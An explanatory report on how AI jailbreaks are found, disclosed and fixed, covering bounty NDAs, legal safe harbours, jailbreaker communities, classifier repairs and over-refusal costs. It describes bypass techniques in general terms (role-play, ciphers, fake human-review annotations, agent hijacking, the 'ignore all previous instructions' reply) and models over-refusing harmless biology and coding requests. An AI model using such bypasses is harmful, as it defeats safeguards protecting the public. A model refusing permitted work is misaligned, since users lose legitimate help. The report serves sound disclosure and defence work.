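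Both biology bounties require confidentiality, and neither specifies when that requirement ends. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express ...". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar clause from OpenAI: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

Under an ordinary embargo, the researcher might report the jailbreak on 1 March and agree to wait 90 days. She could then publish on 30 May even if the company had done nothing to fix it. Under Anthropic's NDA, she would still need the company's permission to publish a year later, even if Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak within a week.

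Anthropic lets her say that the programme exists and that she takes part. She can't reveal the test questions, the models she tested or details of the classifiers without permission. A general ban on disclosing anything else about the programme probably stops her from saying that she won. Anthropic may keep, share and publish the data she submits indefinitely.

The NDA could also stop her from warning the other four companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the terms don't clearly permit a researcher to report the same jailbreak to a second vendor. By contrast, Anthropic's policy for ordinary software flaws promises never to restrict such reports and encourages people to contact every affected company.

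But even Anthropic's ordinary policy isn't a true embargo. It supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them to wait for written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. A company acting in good faith would presumably confirm fairly soon, but if it were slow, a researcher would have to choose between waiting and violating the policy that protects her from a lawsuit.

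The main reason for secrecy is that criminals could use a published jailbreak before the company fixes it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. By itself, this reason justifies secrecy only until there is a fix.

A better argument for longer secrecy is that jailbreak fixes are usually partial. If a retrained classifier blocks the reported wording but misses a close variation, publishing the original prompt would show attackers where to start. The test questions also show what a company considers most dangerous, and replacing them after every report would be expensive. These are good reasons to keep the full prompt, the model's answers and the questions private for a long time, perhaps permanently.

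These reasons do less to justify hiding that the jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that cover prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. Under such an agreement, a researcher could write that a combination of role-play and encoding had defeated a named model's biology safeguards, and that the company took six weeks to respond. This would give customers and officials useful information without helping attackers much, since both kinds of technique are well known.

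This compromise won't work for every finding, because some jailbreaks are so simple that a one-sentence description gives away the method. Somebody would also have to decide how much detail is safe, and if the vendor decides alone, it could still suppress embarrassing findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest using an independent expert for a related problem, the grading of reports. Companies would publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to the expert, and company leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert.

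Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, objects to NDAs for reporting any kind of flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her asking why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation might not pay. The biology programmes do offer substantial money and free access to the model, but a company that refuses to pay can still hold the researcher to the NDA.

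### Legal risk

The researcher has probably already broken her contract with the developer. Developers' usage policies prohibit attempts to get harmful answers, and she needed many of them to find out that her jailbreak was universal. The most likely penalty is the loss of her account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A ban would stop her from checking whether a fix works and could end other research that depends on the same model.

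A more serious but less likely risk comes from laws against hacking. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and somebody could argue that breaking a company's rules makes access unauthorised. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the act over good-faith security research. That policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes jailbreaks, since many companies say that jailbreaks aren't security vulnerabilities.

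Copyright law adds another uncertainty. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In October 2024 the Librarian refused one for research on generative AI, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The office thought the difficulties researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, rather than from the act. The refusal left researchers without an explicit assurance that their work is lawful, but it didn't make jailbreaking illegal. An exemption wouldn't have restored anybody's account.

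A safe harbour could remove much of this risk. Longpre and others drafted one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), with separate legal and technical promises. Under the legal promises, the company agrees not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It treats their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waives any terms of use that would prohibit it. If somebody else sues them, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith.

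The technical promises mostly protect accounts. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, lets suspended users appeal, and restores accounts suspended by mistake. It also agrees not to restrict research on the grounds that the results may hurt its interests. For most researchers, these promises may matter more than the legal ones, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court.

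They are also harder to keep, because a researcher testing a biological jailbreak looks very much like a criminal to the company. Suspending the account at once will sometimes punish a researcher, but waiting to find out who is behind it may let a real attacker continue. Advance registration would help, and the draft includes a research access programme with independent review of proposals. But that again favours people who plan their tests over those who find a jailbreak by accident.

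Anthropic's public policies protect researchers less than this draft would. The company promises not to take legal action against anyone who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The safe harbour clauses don't waive the terms of use or commit the company to restoring accounts. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models, so a researcher who emails Anthropic a jailbreak, as the company asks, can't be sure that its promise not to sue covers how she found it.

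Anthropic's private bounty is clearer, because it authorises participants to attack the model through the access it gives them. That permission makes the NDA more attractive, because a researcher could otherwise lose her account for the same work.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. HackerOne (2026) has since published a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which gives researchers authorisation and legal protection for testing AI systems. It builds on the company's earlier text for ordinary security research. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* argues that an explicit statement is essential because the law is unclear, and that it may also help to distinguish research from a data breach under privacy laws.

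A standard safe harbour text saves researchers from interpreting each company's wording, but it protects them only at companies that adopt it. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy, which HackerOne hosts, has its own safe harbour clause. HackerOne's record of the policy is blank on whether either standard text also applies.

### What a reporting programme needs

Researchers would avoid some of their difficulties if every company opened a channel for jailbreaks and promised not to sue, but someone would still have to read the reports and know what to do with them. Britain's NCSC and AISI put this first in their advice of September 2025. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* reports that the two bodies want developers to have mature security management and disclosure processes before inviting jailbreak reports, because developers without them may mishandle the reports.

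The agencies use the names Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme. They drew on the NCSC's toolkit for software flaws and on AISI's experience testing safeguards and judging a public contest in which people attacked AI agents.

They suggest three principles for running such a programme, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises:

- The scope should be clear enough for participants to know what success looks like.
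- The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launch.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

Anthropic's biology bounty is fairly clear about scope, since participants get the actual questions. It is less clear about what counts as success, because the rubric that determines payment is private. Google's thumbs-down is poor for tracking reports, at least from the user's side. SpaceXAI may have a good system behind its email address, but Barton-Cooper received nothing that would let him follow his report.

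Reviewing safeguards before launch also saves money. A developer that already knows about a common role-play jailbreak can fix it before hundreds of people report it and the first reporter asks for a reward.

To handle a report of a biological jailbreak, a company needs specialists to judge the model's answers and engineers who can change the classifier without blocking too many legitimate questions. It also needs to store the report securely, because a mailbox of working jailbreaks with sample answers would be valuable to an attacker. A small developer might have no such specialists or engineers, and an open inbox could then do harm by leading researchers to believe, wrongly, that someone was handling their reports.

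This is a reason for small developers to start with a limited programme, but it is a poor excuse for the largest companies, which already employ safety teams and test their models for the same dangers. Small developers could begin by accepting only universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects, using a form with fields for the technique, model version, success rate and type of harm. A staff member could reply with a reference number, which would take little time and confirm to the researcher that her report had arrived.

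The NCSC and AISI caution that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They leave several questions open, including what incentives to offer and how public a programme should be. Anthropic runs a paid, secret programme for biology and an unpaid, open one for cyber. If it published how many valid reports each received and how long the fixes took, other companies would have better evidence for choosing between the two approaches. The comparison would be rough, though, because the two subjects differ.

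## What jailbreakers do with a finding

Somebody who finds a way past a guardrail can report it to the vendor, publish it, share it with a closed group, keep it for their own use or sell it. Most people who try to get past guardrails are ordinary users, and there is very little evidence about how many of them consider reporting what they find.

### Who looks for jailbreaks

About one UK adult in eleven had tried to get around a chatbot's refusal by mid-2024, if the respondents to one survey were typical. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, then questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 351 remembered a chatbot refusing them something, and 231 had tried to get the answer anyway. Counting all 231 as jailbreakers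 uses a broad definition, since some failed and some only reworded a question.

The 231 people gave three reasons about equally often: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another felt the chatbot had misread an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking". They don't report asking people what they did after an attempt succeeded.

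A much smaller group does this persistently and in public. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, security testers, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

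Most of the jailbreakers said they did it out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about harm, and one wanted the public to understand that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". Some had professional reasons, including one who hoped somebody would hire him to do it. Others liked the attention, and one person's request for a pop song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales* reached about 100,000 people.

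The interviewees exchanged ideas on Twitter (now X), the discussion site Reddit and the chat services Discord and Slack. One interviewee thought the active group on Twitter was a dozen people at most. People who attack models professionally also had an invitation-only Slack. Some interviewees treated attacking models as a game and challenged friends to make a model recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead.

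Competitions make the game more formal. In HackAPrompt, a global contest with ten levels of difficulty, contestants usually had to get a model to print "I have been PWNED". The output is harmless and the organisers invited the attack, but Inie and colleagues wonder whether such an artificial goal changes the strategies people use.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but they looked for people who shared their work openly. They also acknowledge that a criminal would be unlikely to confess in an interview. The study is good evidence about why people publish jailbreaks but provides little information about those who hide them.

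In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, six Discord servers and three prompt-sharing websites, and in two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. Only 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most prolific of these refined 36 prompts on three Discord servers over about eight months.

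Reddit and Discord were the main places to share jailbreaks until August 2023. From September, websites such as FlowGPT, where users publish and search for prompts, supplied more than three-quarters of them. (The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", but these are clusters of similarly worded prompts and not groups of people.)

These numbers suggest that there are many amateurs and a small core of enthusiasts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) supports this. It compared real jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats on many measures of complexity and found no significant difference, even for attempts from jailbreak communities. Shen and colleagues found jailbreak prompts to be about 1.5 times as long as regular ones, but a long prompt can still be simple. More sophisticated jailbreaks could exist elsewhere, as the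 2025 study notes, and skilled people have good reasons to keep their best work private.

### Reporting or publishing

A finder who reports a jailbreak may get money, credit and the satisfaction of seeing it fixed. She also takes most of the personal risk, such as having her account closed or being bound by an open-ended NDA. If the vendor does nothing, the public is exposed to the unfixed jailbreak without knowing about it.

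Even established researchers have trouble getting a response. Shen and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, an academic group that had released one of the models, had acknowledged the message. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers listen to it but dispute how severe its findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

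Publishing a jailbreak immediately lets the finder get attention without needing anyone's permission. It also proves that the finder was first, which matters to someone looking for work in the field. Most of the risk falls on third parties, since attackers can use the technique until the vendor blocks it. Legitimate users may also suffer if the vendor responds with a filter that blocks too much.

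Publishing a finding can also benefit the public. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues argued that developers have to hear about prompt injection because they shouldn't build some applications while nobody can fix it. The same argument applies to a company about to rely on a model's guardrails. But publication doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Shen and colleagues identified five prompts that succeeded at least 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

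Some researchers publish their results but withhold the prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how guardrails hold up over long conversations, tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It names the general strategies that worked and offers the full material to researchers on request. It says that no vendor received advance notice, because the strategies were already widely known and the study found no new technical flaw.

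Withholding the prompts protects the public fairly well, but the reason for not telling the vendors is weaker. A vendor may know about a family of techniques and wrongly believe that its latest model resists them. Learning that an old technique still works would help that vendor, and emailing it the exact prompts would have taken little effort.

### Sharing privately, keeping or selling

A closed group gives a finder help and an audience while keeping the technique away from the vendor. Shen and colleagues saw Discord users ask others not to post prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One cluster of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. On average, prompts reached the websites only 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. The delay helps the group but leaves anyone its members might harm at risk. But privacy alone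 isn't a sign of bad intentions, since the professionals' Slack is closed too.

A finder who tells nobody can keep using the jailbreak for longer. This probably harms no one if she is a novelist who wants a murder scene, but other users are far more dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Such people will not report a finding for any reward, so vendors have to rely on monitoring or on somebody else discovering the same technique.

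Other people use these methods to expose bots. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes social media users who try to make a suspected bot reveal itself by replying to it with new instructions. This is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, but it shows that the usual disclosure rules suit some motives poorly. The user wants the trick to work in public, and it mainly harms the bot's operator. Reporting the trick to the model's developer might eventually make the bots harder to catch.

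Finally, a finder can sell the jailbreak. The legal buyers are the bounty programmes and 0DIN, and the main risk with them is doing the work and not being paid. A criminal buyer might pay more, but the sale would put the buyer's future victims at risk, and the seller could face prosecution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave repeat a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher may turn to the black market if no legitimate channel pays well. They don't give an example of such a sale.

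There is somewhat better evidence of a trade in services built on jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found jailbreak prompts in underground services that exploit public models, and they saw users of prompt-sharing websites package a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made product. Such services may be easier to sell than the prompt itself, because a buyer who has seen a prompt can copy it, and the prompt may lose its value as soon as the model's vendor notices it.

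### Bans on jailbreak forums

Websites that host these communities can also restrict what finders do. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. The forum had more than 229,000 users, up from 13,500 roughly two years earlier, when Shen and colleagues collected their data. PiunikaWeb also reported that X was changing its terms to make jailbreaking a punishable offence. That could affect far more than one forum, because many finders publish on X.

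The RoboRhythms blog post *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* calls the ban a power move "designed to discourage resistance and normalize silence". It also says that Reddit was enforcing its own rules, not responding to outside legal pressure. The post is a weak source for Reddit's motives, but it shows how easily people who already see guardrails as censorship can see a forum ban the same way.

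The ban probably affected casual users and enthusiasts differently. If most members resembled the accounts that shared a single prompt in 2023, many may have lost interest. The few who work on jailbreaks for months would have more reason to move to a private server. Public sharing could then fall while the most capable people became harder for vendors to watch. This is a guess, and the opposite is possible if private groups lose the steady supply of newcomers from a big public forum.

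Researchers could measure the effect of the ban by copying a method from cybercrime research. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined a global takedown of services that knock websites offline for a fee. It timed how quickly the services came back and followed their users' discussions on forums and Discord. A similar study of jailbreaks would check whether the forum's prompts reappeared elsewhere, how long new prompts kept working and whether vendors received more or fewer reports. The cybercrime study had gaps in its data because the Discord channels were unstable and Discord often banned them quickly, and a jailbreak study would face similar gaps.

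### Whether critics of guardrails report less

Somebody who thinks a guardrail is censorship has reason not to report a way past it, since she would be asking the vendor to block a method she wants to keep working. A bounty might change her mind, but it would have to outweigh both her loss of access and her objection to helping the vendor.

Publishing a jailbreak can also lead the vendor to fix it. Inie and colleagues found that model developers had come to use the best-known jailbreakers' accounts and prompt collections as a resource. A jailbreaker who mainly wants to keep her access should therefore stay quiet or share only with people she trusts, as the Discord users did. Pliny the Liberator also objects to guardrails, yet he posts jailbreaks publicly, where vendors can see them too. He may value the public demonstration more than any single prompt, or expect to find another one easily.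 Seeing guardrails as censorship gives a jailbreaker a reason not to report a finding to the vendor, but she may still publish it, share it privately or keep it to herself.

Whether jailbreakers report a finding should depend partly on what the guardrail protects. Most critics accept the blocks on weapons and child exploitation material, so the same person might keep quiet about a way to write violent fiction but report a way to get help with a pathogen. A universal jailbreak makes this choice harder because one technique may do both, and jailbreakers who report it to stop the weapon could lose the fiction too. If the vendor refused less fiction, they would have less to lose by reporting, which gives the vendor a security reason to reduce over-refusal.

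People who see guardrails as security don't always report their findings either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the temporary bounty that preceded its current one for biology, promised the full reward only to the first successful entrant and put all findings under an NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were mostly critical. They objected that the NDA would silence participants, that entrants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report. One commenter was interested in the subject but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

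Others in the discussion thought the reward was small for such a wealthy company and suspected a publicity exercise. One didn't want to end up on a list of dangerous people. A few complained about the guardrails themselves, including one whose code for analysing coronavirus sequences had triggered a refusal. But most of the criticism was about the terms of reporting, such as pay, secrecy and who could take part, rather than the idea of fixing jailbreaks. A vendor might therefore get more reports by improving its terms, without changing anybody's opinion of guardrails.

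The discussion is weak evidence, however, because the commenters chose to take part, few gave any sign of having a working jailbreak, and saying online that they would refuse an NDA did not commit them to refusing one. Some might sign if they had a finding worth the full $25,000.

The evidence linking the censorship view to reporting is also anecdotal. It consists of Pliny's statements, the requests for secrecy on Discord and the angry response to Reddit's ban. Even the Discord requests are ambiguous, because a person may want to avoid detection without having any opinion about free speech. The systematic studies provide little further evidence. Inie and colleagues sorted their interviews under 265 labels, including "censorship", which they left in an uncategorised group. The interviews took place within about two months of ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have hardened since. Grosse and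 Ebert offered their respondents three motives, none of which was an objection to the refusal itself.

A better survey would ask people about their most recent successful jailbreak. It would record what the guardrail was blocking, whether they thought the block was legitimate, whether they knew of a way to report the jailbreak, and what they did with it. The link would be supported if critics reported less often than others who had found the same kind of jailbreak and had the same channel available. If the difference disappeared among people who knew of a decent channel, the channels would be the more likely explanation.

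Researchers could also show finders hypothetical bounties, randomly varying the reward, the NDA and the type of guardrail, to see which affect their willingness to report. Vendors could check the answers against real behaviour. OpenAI, for example, knows whether applications rose after it doubled its biology reward in July 2026. None of these methods would reach people who keep jailbreaks for serious crimes, but a reporting programme is unlikely to persuade those people anyway.

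## How vendors fix jailbreaks and what the fixes cost

A vendor can quickly block the exact prompt in a jailbreak report, but a slightly different prompt often gets past the block. A more durable fix takes longer and usually blocks more honest users. Anthropic faced both problems in repairing Claude Fable 5, which it finished before the model returned from its suspension.

### From report to release

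Vendors have described their repairs only in part, but their accounts suggest a fairly standard order of work. Engineers first reproduce the report by running the prompt many times on the version the finder used. They record how often it works so that they can tell later whether a fix has made any difference. They also find out which guardrail failed, since a prompt that stops the model from refusing needs a different repair from one that hides a request from a classifier.

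They then try the technique on other requests to see how broadly it works. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating framework covers this step. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum wants teams at different companies to be able to rely on its ratings when they develop patches.

While engineers work on a lasting fix for a dangerous jailbreak, the vendor needs a stopgap. It can block the exact wording, suspend accounts that use it, or make the classifier stricter. A classifier typically scores each request, and the vendor sets the threshold for blocking. Changing that threshold requires no retraining, but it affects everyone whose requests look slightly suspicious. Anthropic plans to begin such measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, for example one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels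 around the clock.

Next, the engineers generate variants of the jailbreak, by hand or with software. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), that searches for prompt injections that work on the company's browser agent. The same approach works for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers used software to improve a weak jailbreak step by step until it was universal. The engineers use the variants to train the new guardrail, but they need to hold some back for testing. Otherwise they will learn only that the guardrail recognises examples it has already seen.

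The vendor can retrain either the classifier or the model. Retraining the model may give a deeper fix, but it takes longer and can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company retrained a classifier that learns from a "constitution", written rules on what content to block or allow. Staff rewrote the rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier on it.

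Before release, the vendor has to test the new guardrail on ordinary requests as well as harmful ones, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass any test of only harmful requests. The vendor keeps testing after release because later changes can make an old jailbreak work again. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its biology refusal test changed from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that vendors keep modifying their guardrails, so last month's result may not apply to the current guardrail.

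### One prompt, one technique or a whole class

Blocking one prompt has almost no effect on honest users, because hardly anybody else would type the same text. This fix also fails soonest, because an attacker only has to reword the prompt until the filter stops matching it, which may take a few minutes. Anyone who already uses a different wording won't notice the fix. FAR.AI could build more than 100 million variants from its 67 basic techniques, so a vendor can't list them all.

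To block a technique, the classifier has to learn what the technique's variants have in common, such as the use of a fictional setting to request attack code. The attacker then has to find a new technique, because rewording the old one no longer works. The June repair of Fable 5 was of this kind.

The most durable fixes remove a weakness that many techniques rely on. The government testers found they could hide harmful requests from Anthropic's classifiers with ciphers and swapped characters. Anthropic says its improved detection recognises such content "regardless of encoding method", a claim that is probably too strong, since nobody can test every encoding. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded the whole harmful exchange, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that single exploit.

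Fixing a whole class of jailbreaks can block too many legitimate requests. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's guardrails by presenting a security review as ordinary repairs. Blocking all requests to repair code would have blocked a lot of what programmers pay for. Anthropic had to block a narrower set of requests, which leaves room for another technique just outside it.

### The Fable 5 classifier

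Fable 5's unusually large safety margin works partly as a buffer against jailbreaks. The classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so it may still block a harmful request disguised to look somewhat more innocent. A small margin would let the same request through.

The classifier that Anthropic trained in June blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the company doesn't say how many attempts it made. The figure applies only to "the specific technique" in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier handles similar techniques.

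The new classifier in effect widened the margin again, because it flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging and repairing known flaws among the benign uses its classifiers aren't intended to block, so by its own rules these extra blocks are mistakes. The company hasn't published how many there are.

The guardrails were already interfering with independent testing before the repair. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%. Even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered.

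Rerouting disrupts users less than a refusal because they still get an answer, though from an older model. But it also limits the protection the June fix can provide. Opus 4.8 matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, so an attacker caught by the new classifier might still get the same result from Opus 4.8, unless that model refuses. The fix makes more sense as protection against harder tasks, where Fable 5 might find something that Opus 4.8 can't.

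The June classifier may no longer be in use. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it also "adjusted safety interventions", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### What a small rise in false alarms costs

Because attackers are rare, a slightly stricter classifier can block thousands more honest requests for each extra harmful one it stops. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 10 million coding requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. The old classifier blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's, while its replacement blocks 99% and 1.5%. The replacement therefore stops 4 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 50,000 more honest ones.

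| | Old classifier | New classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked | 95 | 99 | 4 |
| Honest requests blocked | about 100,000 | about 150,000 | about 50,000 |

The new classifier blocks about 12,500 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it blocks. It looks much better if the vendor reports only that the share of attacks getting through fell from 5% to 1%.

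Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. If each false alarm wastes one minute, honest users lose about 208 hours for each additional harmful request the classifier stops. That would be justified if the request would have led to ransomware in a hospital, but not if the attacker wanted a bug that any scanner can find. Blocking four more requests also may not prevent four attacks, because the attackers can try again.

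The average false-alarm rate doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are spread across users. Suppose a new classifier raises the share of requests blocked by mistake from 1% to 1.5%, and all the extra false alarms fall on the 2% of requests that concern security. The classifier would then block an additional quarter of those requests. Some security professionals would find the model almost useless, though most customers would notice nothing.

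A vendor can block fewer legitimate requests by learning more about who is asking. Anthropic, for example, gives verified life science professionals access to several of its models with more permissive biology guardrails. If the checks work, attackers should be even rarer among verified users than among the public, so the vendor can loosen the guardrails for them without taking on much more risk.

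### How much models over-refuse

A fair test of over-refusal measures harmful and harmless requests together, since a model can do well on either by treating all requests alike. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and gave each one a harmless partner on the same subject. For example, one harmless prompt asks for an account of a famous robbery in Boston in 1950, while its partner asks for a version updated to defeat modern security. The researchers, who mostly work at the data company Scale AI, tested 26 models. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better:

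| Model | Risk on adversarial prompts | Over-refusal on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

In these four rows, the safer models refuse more harmless requests, but the size of the trade-off varies a lot. o1's over-refusal rate was about a quarter of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and its risk score was only moderately higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro's over-refusal rate was a few points lower than o1's, but its risk score was three times as high. A vendor with a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore hope to reduce over-refusal while keeping most of the model's protection, though Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused less and had a much higher risk score.

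These models are now old, so their scores shouldn't be used to judge current ones. Knight and colleagues also left out cyberattacks, partly because they couldn't separate harmful from legitimate uses clearly enough. Anthropic has the same difficulty with debugging, so the benchmark probably omits the cases where over-refusal is hardest to prevent.

More recently, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, because it judged that the model could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon. It says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier of August 2026 reduced biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model, Opus 5, by about 85%. Users can now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design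 still go to Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

This fix reduced blocking, using much the same process as a jailbreak fix. A few weeks of work on the rules removed most of the fallbacks, which suggests that some of them were the result of haste. But the 85% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content, but didn't publish catch rates from before and after the change.

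Other companies report progress on both measures. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) says Grok 4.6 was the strongest model in a LatchBio test at refusing disguised hazards while still completing routine biology. However, this summary of the test is xAI's own, and FAR.AI had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 a few weeks earlier.

### Testing with government institutes

CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK work with some vendors to test guardrails before attackers can reach them. Anthropic gave the two institutes versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so testers could develop an attack on an easy version and then refine it against harder ones. Testers also saw the classifiers' scores, which showed them whether changing a prompt had brought them closer to getting through. The institutes and the company were in contact every day during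 critical phases.

A successful attack with this much access shows that a weakness exists, but not how easily an outsider would find it. Knowing about the weakness still helps vendors fix it. The institutes found several flaws in early versions of the classifiers, and Anthropic says it has patched them. One flaw let a request through when it included false annotations, such as a claim that a human had reviewed the exchange.

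OpenAI's work with the institutes included ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and take actions for a user. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The security company Zenity disclosed another agent flaw, AgentForger, to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June, SecurityWeek reports.

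Those repairs were much faster than the one for Fable 5, which took Anthropic more than two weeks. The difference probably has more to do with the flaws than with the companies. Engineers can stop an attack that depends on a chain of steps by blocking any one of them, and some of the steps in CAISI's chain were conventional bugs that they could patch. Fable 5 had no such bug to patch, and Anthropic also had to satisfy the government before it could release anything.

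Before launching ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked 16 researchers with relevant doctorates to look for ways to misuse it in biology. They submitted 110 attacks, and 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. VentureBeat reports that testers also found seven universal exploits, and it attributes the main breakthrough to UK AISI's access to the agent's internal reasoning. OpenAI's engineers wrote fixes before the release.

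Most public information about this cooperation comes from the vendors, who chose which findings to describe. The institutes' participation makes the accounts more credible, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether a particular fix worked.

### Whether guardrails are getting harder to break

The best-known evidence of progress comes from AISI, whose testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

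The comparison is evidence of improvement, but the fortyfold increase overstates how much harder it became to invent a jailbreak. Davies, who presented the figures, explained that his team broke the first model with a public attack they already knew. The ten minutes therefore cover only the use of an existing technique, while the seven hours include the search for one that worked. A vendor could achieve much of that increase by fixing the jailbreaks already on the internet, which is worth doing and which not every vendor has done. The latest models from some companies took his team about 30 minutes to break, and those from others took about five hours.

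UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found the improvement only in certain models and for certain kinds of request. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Seven hours of expert work would put off most casual users, but a criminal group or a government could easily spend that long.

Models don't seem to become robust just by becoming more capable. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Davies credits the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. He expects attackers to keep developing better methods in response.

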